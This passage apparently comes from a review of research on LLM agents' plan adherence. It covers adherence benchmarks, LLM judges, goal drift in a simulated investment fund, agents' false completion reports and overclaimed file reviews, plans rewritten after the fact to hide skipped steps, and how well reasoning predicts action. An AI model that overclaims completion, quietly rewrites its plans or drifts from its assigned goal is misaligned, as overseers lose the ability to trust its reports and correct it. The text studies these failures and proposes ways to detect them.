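| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
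| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three benchmarks, which matches the first three rows except for Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. With that figure included, the range is 12–45%.

The WebArena results are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table give different figures. According to the text, WebArena plans were short, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, and agents kept them 65.6% to 69.1% of the time. The table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps and the rates above. If the table is right, WebArena plans were no shorter than plans on Mind2Web or SWE-bench, so short plans can't explain the higher rates. Agents also kept plans of the same length more often on WebArena. Qwen kept 59.1% of its 4–5-step plans there, compared with 31.5% on Mind2Web and 22.3% on SWE-bench.

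### Longer plans

Agents kept long plans much less often than short ones. Qwen's results show the pattern most clearly:

| Benchmark | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Mind2Web | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

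The other two models show broadly the same decline, with more noise where there were few plans of a given length.

Some decline with plan length is inevitable when a plan counts as kept only if the agent carries out every step. If an agent carries out each step in order with probability p, independently of the others, it keeps a plan of n steps with probability p^n. With p = 0.77 and n at the middle of each length band, this gives 31% for 4–5 steps, 18% for 6–7 and 10% for 8–10. Qwen's figures on Mind2Web are 31.5%, 17.9% and 8.6%. A constant rate of about 0.73 fits the SWE-bench figures nearly as well. The decline on these two benchmarks is what one would expect from an agent that misses about one step in four regardless of the plan's length, so it isn't evidence that the agent loses track of long plans.

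In ALFWorld, by contrast, longer plans seem to go worse at each step as well as overall. A per-step rate of 0.80 fits Qwen's 4–5-step plans and predicts 23% for plans of 6–7 steps, but the actual figure is 9.5%. One likely reason is the limit of 24 actions. ALFWorld doesn't reveal where objects are, so an agent may open half a dozen cupboards before it can finish the first step. Longer plans also tend to belong to harder tasks, such as finding two objects instead of one.

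Oota and colleagues say hierarchical plans are especially hard for an ordinary executor to preserve. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek preserved 11.4% of them, Qwen 4.6% and Gemma 0.8%. But these plans averaged nine or ten steps, while the same models' sequential plans averaged four or five. Preservation rates on ALFWorld were between 0% and 1.2% for plans of 8–10 steps of any type, so length could explain the whole difference.

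Plan type may matter somewhat on Mind2Web. DeepSeek carried out 56.6% of its sequential plans there and 29.0% of its predefined ones, although the two types were similar in average length (4.1 and 4.7 steps). However, the model chose the plan type for each task, so it may have used predefined plans for harder tasks.

### How far to trust the rule

To validate the program, Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge independently whether the agent had kept its plan in 100 ALFWorld runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

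κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two judged independently of the run. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people agreed on 71% of runs. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55%, so their kappa was 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other.

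The program is therefore about as good as a second person, but two people often disagree about whether an agent kept its plan. Oota and colleagues are too generous in taking the similar kappas as a sign that the program has no systematic bias, because kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. The program could get the same score even if it failed many runs that people would pass, so the rates in the table could be several points too low or too high.

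The validation also covered only ALFWorld, and the matching rules differ between benchmarks, so some of WebArena's advantage may come from steps that are easier to match there.

The rule compares an agent's actions with the steps it declared. But a sequential plan is by definition open to revision, so an agent that sensibly changed course would probably count as having abandoned its plan. The rule also fits search plans badly. One search plan in the paper has a route for finding a tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop, and an agent that succeeds by one route has no reason to follow the other. Oota and colleagues accept that search plans aren't directly comparable with the rest.

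The rule is lenient in that an action counts as a match whether or not it worked. In one of the paper's traces, the agent issues a command to put a pillow on the sofa, then immediately repeats it in different words, presumably because the game had rejected the first command. That first command could count as a match by itself.

On SWE-bench, the experimenters blocked all commands that run tests. The prompts for predefined and sequential planners forbid steps that run tests, but the printed prompts for hierarchical planners don't, and one hierarchical plan in the paper ends by running the full test suite. An agent could follow such a plan only by trying a blocked command.

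These problems affect the exact rates more than the overall finding. Even if the true rate on ALFWorld were twice the measured rate, agents would still carry out only about half of their plans.

### What an enforced plan enforces

Oota and colleagues don't apply the same check to the enforced runs. They reason that the order holds by construction, because the log already records which step the program handed to the executor and when. This establishes the order in which the executor received the steps, but not what it did with each one.

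The prompts give the executor a lot of freedom. For predefined, hierarchical and search plans, the printed ALFWorld and SWE-bench prompts call the step or plan a "HINT" and instruct the executor to ignore it if the task needs something else. Only the prompt for sequential plans lacks this instruction. The hierarchical executor also receives the original task, so it can work around a bad step. These instructions are sensible for getting tasks done, but they let the executor depart from the plan even though the program enforces the order in which it reads the plan.

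Oota and colleagues measured how much of each plan the enforced runs completed. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 87% of the steps in its predefined plans, and all of the steps in 58.7% of runs. With hierarchical plans, it completed 81% of the steps, and all of them in 37.1% of runs. On other benchmarks, DeepSeek completed every needed step in only 9.2% of Mind2Web runs and 1.0% of SWE-bench runs with predefined plans, and in 0.5% of SWE-bench runs with hierarchical plans.

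Many of the enforced runs would also fail under a rule that requires every step, so the 12–45% for plans given as text should not be compared with an implied 100% for enforced plans. DeepSeek followed 29.0% of its predefined Mind2Web plans when it received them as text, while 9.2% of enforced runs completed everything. The comparison is rough, because the rule accepts failed attempts and the completion measure seems not to, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks. But it does not suggest that enforcement gets more of a plan done.

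Sequential plans have a 100% completion rate on both ALFWorld and SWE-bench, but the system can rewrite the rest of the plan after each step, so the steps it drops presumably no longer count.

### Where the higher success rates come from

The paper's most striking result is that enforcement raises DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92 with the search pattern, the best of the four. The model writes up to four different plans, and a separate executor tries each one in a freshly reset environment. A model acting as judge then picks the most promising attempt without access to the true result. DeepSeek made an average of 3.3 attempts per ALFWorld task.

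Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same kind of judge pick one run, to check how much of the gain came from the extra attempts. They also counted how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the best any judge could have done.

| How the agent ran on ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| No plan, three attempts, judge picks one | 52.6% | 66.4% |
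| No plan, three attempts, any success counts | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| Plan as text | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Enforced, predefined | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| Enforced, sequential | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Enforced, hierarchical | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| Enforced, search | 91.8% | 79.6% |
| Enforced, model chooses the type | 72.1% | 66.7% |

For DeepSeek, extra attempts explain only part of the gain, since search beats even the best possible choice among three attempts by over 30 points. For Qwen, they may explain most of it, as the margin is less than 4 points. Search also requires resetting the environment between attempts, which an agent that sends emails or edits live records can't do.

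The hierarchical pattern is a better comparison because it gets only one attempt, and it still raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 84%. But it calls the model many more times, each time on a small piece of the task, so the gain could come from this narrower focus rather than from following a plan more closely. Oota and colleagues argue that computation alone doesn't explain the results, since search used fewer tokens than the hierarchical pattern on ALFWorld and succeeded more often.

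The predefined pattern, which holds the agent most firmly to its written plan, helped the least. Qwen's success rate was 55.0% with an enforced predefined plan and 54.0% with a plan given as text. Patterns that revise the plan, divide it more finely or try several plans produced larger gains. These results only weakly support the idea that agents fail because they don't stick to their plans.

Gains were also smaller on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's success rate was 38.4% with no plan, 36.0% with a plan as text, and 44.2% with the hierarchical pattern. On Mind2Web, none of the enforced patterns beat the 5.8% that DeepSeek achieved with no plan. Pattern-specific execution helped most on longer tasks, especially in ALFWorld.

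The best results all depend on someone already knowing which type of plan works best. When DeepSeek chose the type itself, it succeeded on 72.1% of ALFWorld tasks. Oota and colleagues tested whether its choices suited the tasks by shuffling them at random among the tasks, so that each type was still used the same number of times. The expected success rate after shuffling was slightly higher, at 74.5%. Across all the models and benchmarks they tested, the real choices never did reliably better than shuffled ones. The type of plan a model declares therefore reflects its general preferences more than the task.

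Plan quality didn't predict success either. A judge model scored each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans in the plan-as-text runs averaged 2.84, as high as in any other condition, but only 48% of those runs succeeded. Its search plans averaged 2.53, and 91.8% of those runs succeeded. Within each condition, the correlation between a plan's score and task success was never stronger than 0.18, so the scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

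One reason may be that the judge rated almost all of DeepSeek's plans highly, leaving few low-rated plans to compare them with. The judge also had no information about where the objects were, so a step like "Take the mug from the countertop" would seem reasonable whether or not the mug was there.

### Using a model to judge adherence

It is hard to write rules that match plan steps to actions for every new environment, so some researchers ask a language model to judge adherence instead. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested this approach at Snowflake, a data company. The Goal-Plan-Action (GPA) framework uses separate judges for different aspects of an agent's behaviour. One scores the quality of the plan, and another scores how well the actions follow it, including any steps the agent openly replanned.

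The main test used 117 recorded runs of a Hugging Face research agent, in which a manager model writes plans and delegates work to a search agent. People had marked the errors in these runs for an earlier benchmark, and Jia and colleagues had annotators sort each error into one or more categories. The researchers used half of the runs to develop the judges' prompts and the other half to test them.

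In the test half, 65 of the 281 errors were failures of plan adherence and only 14 were failures of plan quality. The annotators for the earlier benchmark had rated 52 of the 65 adherence failures (80%) as high-impact, compared with 129 of the 281 errors overall (46%). This is moderate evidence that departing from the plan was a bigger problem for this agent than planning badly. The figures are counts of errors, so they don't show what fraction of its plans the agent followed.

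The adherence judge used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. Its prompt included a general definition of adherence, a description of the agent, and one or two examples that people had labelled. The judge caught 89% of the adherence errors that annotators had identified, but its precision was 52%, so nearly half of the errors it flagged weren't adherence errors according to the annotators.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the judge's true precision is higher, because it found some errors that the original annotators missed. But their published figures, including the 79% accuracy, fit a count made only over the 281 errors the annotators marked, with 58 hits, 7 misses and about 53 false alarms. If they counted this way, the false alarms were real errors that the annotators had put in other categories, so missed errors can't explain them. The judge was good at finding errors but much less good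 at deciding whether they involved the plan. Jia and colleagues recommend it for debugging, where a person reviews every flag.

The judge did better at scoring whole runs. The judge and a human annotator each scored the runs from 0 to 3 for adherence, and a second person checked the annotator's scores. The judge's scores and the human scores correlated at 0.92 on the test runs. When scores of 1 and 2 were counted as the same, the two matched 86% of the time. Kappa between them was 0.77 on the test runs and 0.82 on the development runs. When the judge scored the same runs five times, its agreement with itself was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for which 1 is perfect.

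These figures are much higher than the kappas of 0.31 and 0.34 for Oota and colleagues' rule, but the two tasks are quite different. The GPA judge's prompt was written for one agent that produces explicit plans. Its scale also allows partial credit, so the judge doesn't have to give a yes or no when the agent mostly followed its plan. Merging the middle scores makes the task easier still, because an agent that carried out only a small part of its plan then gets the same score as one that carried out most of it. The judge's scores are probably good enough to compare two versions of the same agent, but they are less useful for telling whether a particular step happened.

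A judge built on another model would need its own validation. Oota and colleagues use a rubric modelled on this framework, but their main judge is Gemma-4-26B. They instruct the judge not to assume that a step happened just because the task succeeded, a reasonable precaution because a good result could easily bias the score.

Neither approach works without a recorded plan. Jia and colleagues left adherence out of their tests on a coding agent and on Snowflake's own data agent because the recorded runs contained no explicit plan. The agents may have had a plan, but nobody could compare it with their actions.

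### One thought and the next action

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examines a much narrower question, whether an agent does what it has just written that it will do. The study sampled 120 recorded runs, 40 from each of the coding agents RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About 10 of each agent's runs were successful. The runs contain 2,822 iterations, each consisting of a thought, an action and its result.

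The researchers read the runs and labelled how each part related to the next, which gave about 14,000 labelled pairs. They discussed unclear cases together. They counted a thought and an action as aligned if the action followed logically from the thought. For example, the thought "I need to inspect usages of function foo" aligns with a search for calls to foo.

The share of actions that did not align with the thought before them was very small:

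| Agent | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

Bouzenia and Pradel argue that even a single misalignment can cause failure or waste a lot of effort. In one RepairAgent run, the agent planned to refine its fix at iteration 5 but submitted an empty one instead. It had a correct patch available at iteration 6, but the confusion that followed the empty fix kept the run going until iteration 38. They also found that 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a misalignment, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs.

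The case is convincing on its own, but the comparison of failed and successful runs is weaker than it looks. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 iterations and its successful runs 22, so the failed runs had more chances for a misalignment. If each iteration had a 1.4% chance of one, about 43% of 40-iteration runs and 27% of 22-iteration runs would contain at least one. In fact, 40% of failed runs and 10% of successful runs did. With only 10 successful runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve, even if misalignment were equally common in both groups. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causes.

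Labelling whether an action follows logically from a thought also requires judgement, and a vague thought such as "I should investigate further" is compatible with almost any action. For AutoCodeRover, the researchers had to extract the thoughts from partly structured logs, and they took the text before each tool call as the thought. The agents used older models, including GPT-3.5 in RepairAgent, so the rates may not hold for current models.

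Still, agents that almost always act on their latest thought can fail to keep most of their plans. The agent writes each thought just before the one action it covers, with the latest result in view. It can also change direction between one thought and the next, which happened at least once in 37 of RepairAgent's 40 runs and 34 of OpenHands' 40. In one OpenHands run, the agent spent six iterations reading the code for a file-path field, then turned to reproducing the reported problem. In a run like this, every action could match its thought even if the agent had dropped a plan it wrote at the start.

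## Open replanning, unannounced changes and plans rewritten after the fact

An agent that abandons its plan may announce the change before acting, act differently without mentioning it, or edit the plan afterwards. Suppose the plan is to wash a cup and put it in cabinet 1, but cabinet 1 turns out to be full. Each column below is a short log of one possible run.

| Time | Open replanning | Unannounced change | After-the-fact rewriting |
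|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: wash cup, put it in cabinet 1 | Plan: wash cup, put it in cabinet 1 | Plan: wash cup, put it in cabinet 1 |
| 2 | Action: wash cup | Action: wash cup | Action: wash cup |
| 3 | Action: open cabinet 1 (full) | Action: open cabinet 1 (full) | Action: open cabinet 1 (full) |
| 4 | New plan: wash cup, put it in cabinet 2 | Action: put cup in cabinet 2 | Action: put cup in cabinet 2 |
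| 5 | Action: put cup in cabinet 2 | (plan unchanged) | Plan edited: wash cup, put it in cabinet 2 |

The cup ends up clean and in cabinet 2 in all three cases. With open replanning, a supervisor can read the new plan in time to object. An unannounced change gives no warning, but anyone who later compares the plan with the actions will see the mismatch. Rewriting the plan afterward removes the mismatch, so the finished plan and the list of actions are the same as after open replanning, and only the order of the last two entries differs.

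Using another cabinet is harmless, but the same kind of edit can hide an important omission. If the agent skips the washing and then deletes "wash cup" from the plan, the remaining plan matches its actions. The agent can also hide the omission by leaving the plan unchanged and falsely marking the washing as done.

Some late edits to a plan only record what changed. A note such as "used cabinet 2 because cabinet 1 was full" misleads nobody if the original step is still visible.

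### Changes that improve a plan

*PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent built to replan openly. When progress stalls or a step becomes impossible, the agent identifies why the plan no longer works, writes a new one, and resumes acting.

Such changes are often worth making. Aghzal and colleagues had web agents write a second plan after exploring the site with their first. The new plans were less like human-written plans for the same tasks, with perfect matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1%. But the agents completed noticeably more subgoals with them, presumably because they now knew how the site worked. A measure that treated every departure from the original plan as a fault would have penalised these agents for changes that helped them.

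Unannounced changes are easy to make when the program doesn't treat the plan as a commitment. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares current agents with older designs that had an explicit policy for reconsidering a program's intentions. One agent it reviews can revise its strategy after reflecting on results, but has no lasting, authoritative record of what it intends and no explicit rules for continuing, suspending or abandoning a plan. In such an agent, the program does nothing when an action departs from the plan. HiPER's SWITCH and KEEP decisions at least require the model to declare whether its subgoal has changed, though the model can still write KEEP and do something else.

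### Which version of the plan a score uses

Suppose an agent plans to find a cup, wash it and put it in a cabinet, but skips the washing. It has completed two of its three steps, or 67%. If it then deletes the washing step from the plan, a score based on the latest plan rises to 100%, although the agent has done nothing more.

In Oota and colleagues' enforced runs on ALFWorld, agents that could revise the rest of their plan after each step completed 100% of their steps with all three models, while agents held to a fixed plan completed 86% to 93%. The agents replanned openly, so these scores aren't evidence that they rewrote their plans after the fact, but the scores also don't show that they followed their original plans.

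The perfect scores probably result partly from how the steps are counted. With DeepSeek, the replanning agents averaged 4.07 planned steps and 4.07 completed steps per task, and the two averages also matched for the other models. But DeepSeek succeeded on only 63.3% of the tasks, with a limit of 24 actions per task, so at least a few of the failed runs probably stopped with a step unfinished. Steps that the agent dropped or never reached presumably weren't counted.

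The appendix supports this reading. For Mind2Web and SWE-bench, it describes adherence as the share of "needed" steps completed, as distinct from redundant or obsolete ones, but it doesn't specify which version of a revised plan the total comes from. Replanning doesn't guarantee a perfect score, though. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek completed 80.0% of its needed steps when it could replan and 55.8% when it couldn't.

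An agent's score can depend on whether its actions are compared with its first plan or its latest one. Suppose an agent writes a six-step plan, completes two steps, openly replaces the other four with two new ones, and completes those. It scores two out of six against the first plan and four out of four against the latest. The first score shows how well the original plan predicted the agent's actions, which matters to anyone who approved that plan. The second shows whether the executor carries out its current instructions. An agent that replanned before every action could score 100% on the latest plan even if its first plan bore no relation to what it did.

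Oota and colleagues use a language model to judge whether agents adhere to their plans. If an agent explicitly revises its remaining plan, the judge has to score it against the revised version, which is fair to an agent that replans sensibly. Because the prompt refers to the "remaining" plan, a careful judge might reject a change to a step the agent had already passed. But the prompt doesn't instruct the judge to check whether the revision came before the action.

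The quality judge, by contrast, sees only the initial plan. A run can therefore get a high quality score for a plan the agent abandoned, and a high adherence score for a later plan whose quality nobody assessed. This may partly explain why plan quality is only weakly linked to success in the replanning runs.

Jia and colleagues handle revisions more carefully in their plan-quality prompt. They instruct the judge to extract the initial plan and each later plan separately, along with the agent's stated reason for the change. The judge then decides whether the errors or observations before the new plan justified it. At this step, the judge could also check whether the agent was already following the new plan when it wrote it.

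### Goal drift

An agent's goal can change as well as its plan. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, AI, Ethics, and Society conference, 2025) measured this in a simulated stock market. It tested four models from 2024, using tools and prompts but no further training: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Each model managed a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave the model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks suited this goal and others suited a competing one, such as maximising profit. In one setting, employees and investors sent emails complaining about the fund's direction, and news articles praised its competitors, but nobody told the model to change its goal.

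In another setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to notice and return to that goal. The experimenters varied the temporary phase from 2 to 64 steps, and in some runs they added the emails and news articles after it.

The main measure was

drift = φ_baseline − φ_test

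where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks suited to its assigned goal. The baseline is a run with no pressure and no temporary goal. If the agent invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift score is 0.2. (A negative result counts as 0.) A second score covers inaction, meaning that the agent keeps stocks it should have sold after the temporary phase.

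All four models drifted in at least some conditions. Under pressure from emails and news, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. A stronger system prompt, telling the model to pursue only its assigned goal, reduced drift significantly. With a temporary goal, drift grew as the temporary phase got longer, even with the stronger prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 of these runs.

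At the end of each run, the experimenters asked the agent to state the goal it was generally following. Another language model classified the answer as the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture. The models that drifted more in their trades also stated a changed goal more often. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of the runs with a temporary goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The changed goals were almost always mixtures when the emails and news articles were absent, but three of the models sometimes stated the competing goal outright when they were present.

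Statements matched behaviour less closely for inaction. In the hardest condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an inaction score of 0.72 because it kept stocks from the profit phase, but it still stated its original goal. That answer accurately reflected its purchases but was misleading about the stocks it kept.

A model that has drifted from its instructions may therefore describe its current behaviour fairly well but misstate those instructions. A supervisor has to check the original prompt to find out what the agent was supposed to do.

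Arike and colleagues asked the agent for its goal only once, when its context already contained its trades. The agent may have adopted the new goal early and traded accordingly, or it may have inferred a goal from its past trades when asked. In the second case, it would have rewritten its goal, rather than a plan, after the fact. Asking every few steps would help distinguish these possibilities, but the question might remind the agent of its original goal and change the result.

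There is some evidence that the models based their actions on their own past behaviour. When the experimenters replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was mostly much lower. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. Arike and colleagues consider this only suggestive evidence that the models were copying patterns in their context, because most correlations with the original drift scores weren't statistically significant.

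### False reports of completion

Studies of final reports give much better numbers for current agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. They tested twelve models on five such tasks, with 20 runs of each (one model refused three of the tasks). All the files fitted in the models' contexts, and the prompts asked the agents to report the scope of their review.

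The experimenters then checked the recorded tool calls and counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language-model judge, given the list of unread files, decided whether the agent's report had disclosed that they were unread. The table shows the results for six of the models and overall.

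| Model | Left a file untouched | Of those: admitted it | Of those: did not mention it | Of those: claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78.0% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.0% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
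| All twelve models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The explicit false claims, which occurred in 35.9% of all runs, are the strongest evidence here. Leaving out the gap is also misleading, but it doesn't require the agent to assert anything false.

These claims can hide missed defects. The experimenters had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate part of the work to subagents raised coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

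*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked each claim in 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the records of the preceding work. In 37.2% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

Most such claims may be about results rather than skipped steps. Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misreported whether, when or how the agent had taken an action. In a typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The agent had done this work, but the branch was in the wrong repository, so the changes never reached the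 pull request the user wanted updated.

The split may understate how common false accounts of actions are, because users notice a broken program more easily than a check that never happened. Such omissions are easy to measure in file reviews, which may be one reason Smyth and colleagues found so many.

Agents' final reports seem more reliable when they admit unfinished work than when they claim completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared these reports with the agents' own records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The samples are small, but a supervisor with limited time should probably check the reports that claim completion first.

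Other evidence shows that the problem is familiar but doesn't give a rate per task. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in them. In one session, a developer asked for an item-by-item check, and the agent replied that all 10 tasks were complete. The developer then hit an error caused by a missing database column.

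Model developers also look for this behaviour. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" for the Claude 5 family in its system cards (the safety and testing documents published with its models). OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours that OpenAI found in coding traffic.

### What a record has to keep

None of these studies counts plans or task lists that agents rewrote to fit their actions, and no published count seems to exist. The closest thing researchers have measured is the accuracy of agents' final reports, but an agent can misreport its work without changing its plan, or rewrite its plan and then accurately report what it did.

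In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. After the user questioned the number, the agent recounted the files and corrected the total in STATE.md, the project file where it was recorded. This was a counting mistake, with no sign that the agent had changed a plan to hide a deviation. But agents that resume work in a fresh context rely on such records, so an uncorrected error can carry over into the next session.

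To detect rewriting, a program needs to save every version of the plan and every action, each with its time. Each action is compared with the latest version of the plan written before it. If the action doesn't fit that version and the agent later edits the plan to match the action, the edit may be after-the-fact rewriting. If no later version fits, the agent never updated the plan to reflect what it did.

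This rule distinguishes the three logs in the cup example. We could also use it to measure rewriting by scoring every run twice, once against the plan in force at each action and once against the final plan. A run that scores low on the plan in force and high on the final plan is worth checking for rewriting.

The program should also record completion marks, with their times and the results that support them. The surrounding program has to do the recording because an agent that can alter the log can alter the evidence. If the agent overwrites a plan file, only the latest version remains, and version control helps only if something saves each edit.

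Some existing designs come close. *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats plans as lasting documents that people can review. Its planner keeps the full plan history and can revise the remaining steps without changing the record of completed ones.

The record should also include the original request. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), an agent finds tasks in the messages and documents of a simulated workplace and writes its own entry for each. A new session later carries out the task, starting from that entry instead of the request, although it also goes back to the messages and documents. If the entry omits a requirement and the session misses it too, the work will be wrong even though it matches the agent's task list.

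Saved versions also let researchers check an agent's claims about testing. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both of its development cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run.

Timestamps can't always show whether an agent changed its plan before or after acting. A model may write a plan change and an action in the same reply, so the record also needs their order within the reply. Judgments of whether an action fits a plan are unreliable too, as the weak agreement between people in Oota and colleagues' validation shows, and any count of rewrites would include those errors. A late edit that fits the action may also be an honest update to the plan, so someone has to read what the agent wrote about the change.

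Methods for checking final reports against saved records are more developed. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and looks for evidence in the preceding record. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector's underlying model caught 59.7% when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector used their taxonomy of errors, so part of the gain may come from how well that taxonomy fits their annotations.

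Checking the result can catch a false completion mark even if the agent has rewritten its plan. *StructAgent* (2026) audits an agent's claim to be done before accepting it. In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It claimed to have finished when only eight cells were correct, and a separate auditing step rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled. This kind of check works when the task specifies the required result. It wouldn't reveal that an agent had skipped a planned approval or safety check that leaves no trace in the finished spreadsheet.

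## Whether the written reasoning or plan causes the action

An agent's actions can match its plan even if the plan had no effect on them. The model writes the plan and picks its actions from the same context, so the task and the scene can produce both.

The text usually contains both reasons and a decision. In "The cup is dirty, so I'll go to the sink", the action might depend on "go to the sink" but not on "The cup is dirty". Experiments from 2026 suggest that actions follow stated decisions very closely, but that decisions follow stated reasons less reliably. These experiments used prompted models rather than models trained in two levels.

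### Reasons, decisions and actions in a poker game

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two links separately in Texas Hold'em poker. The game suits this because a simple rule gives a reference action from two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

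If the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4. A call gains chips on average when equity is above 0.4.

One of the prompts told the model to reason step by step, write its decision on a separate line, and then give the action in a format the game could read. Wang counted how often the stated decision and the action differed, using two programs to identify the decision. One read the decision line, and the other searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one.

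| Model | Mismatch, decision line | Replies with a readable line | Mismatch, guessed from free text | Replies with a readable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 95% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 100% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 62% | not meaningful | 0.7% |

Most of the apparent gap between words and actions came from the second program. A player weighing its options mentions several of them, and the last one mentioned is often not the one it chose. This result concerns one crude method and doesn't discredit studies in which people read the text. But a program that guesses an agent's plan from loose prose could make a similar error, which would make the agent look less consistent than it is.

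The low mismatch rates don't show that the decision line caused the action. The model writes the two almost next to each other in one reply, so we would expect them to agree closely even if the line had no effect on the action. DeepSeek-Reasoner's mismatch rate also leaves out the 38% of replies that ended without a decision line.

To check the earlier link, Wang had Haiku write four labelled lines giving its equity, its pot odds, the rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise because equity was above 0.217. Haiku copied out the rule correctly but decided to call, explaining that its hand was marginal against several opponents.

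Haiku misapplied the rule in this way in 11.3% of its fully readable decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%, so most decisions did follow from the stated numbers. Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious, meaning the model called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Its equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Trouble with arithmetic would presumably produce errors in both directions.

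Wang then added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically and raise even with a weak-looking hand. In a new run that compared the two prompts at one table, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Wang concludes that the model hedges by default and that a prompt can partly suppress this.

That seems right, although Haiku copied the rule from the prompt rather than devising it. The simplest reading is that the model never fully adopted the rule and based its decision partly on an impression of the hand that the labelled lines had no room for. In the example, that impression appears in the sentence after the decision, so a supervisor who read only the four lines would think the rule had determined the decision.

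### What changing the text can show

None of these counts involves changing the text. The swap test is one of four common ways to do that:

| Method | What the experimenter does | What a changed action suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the action | The missing part mattered |
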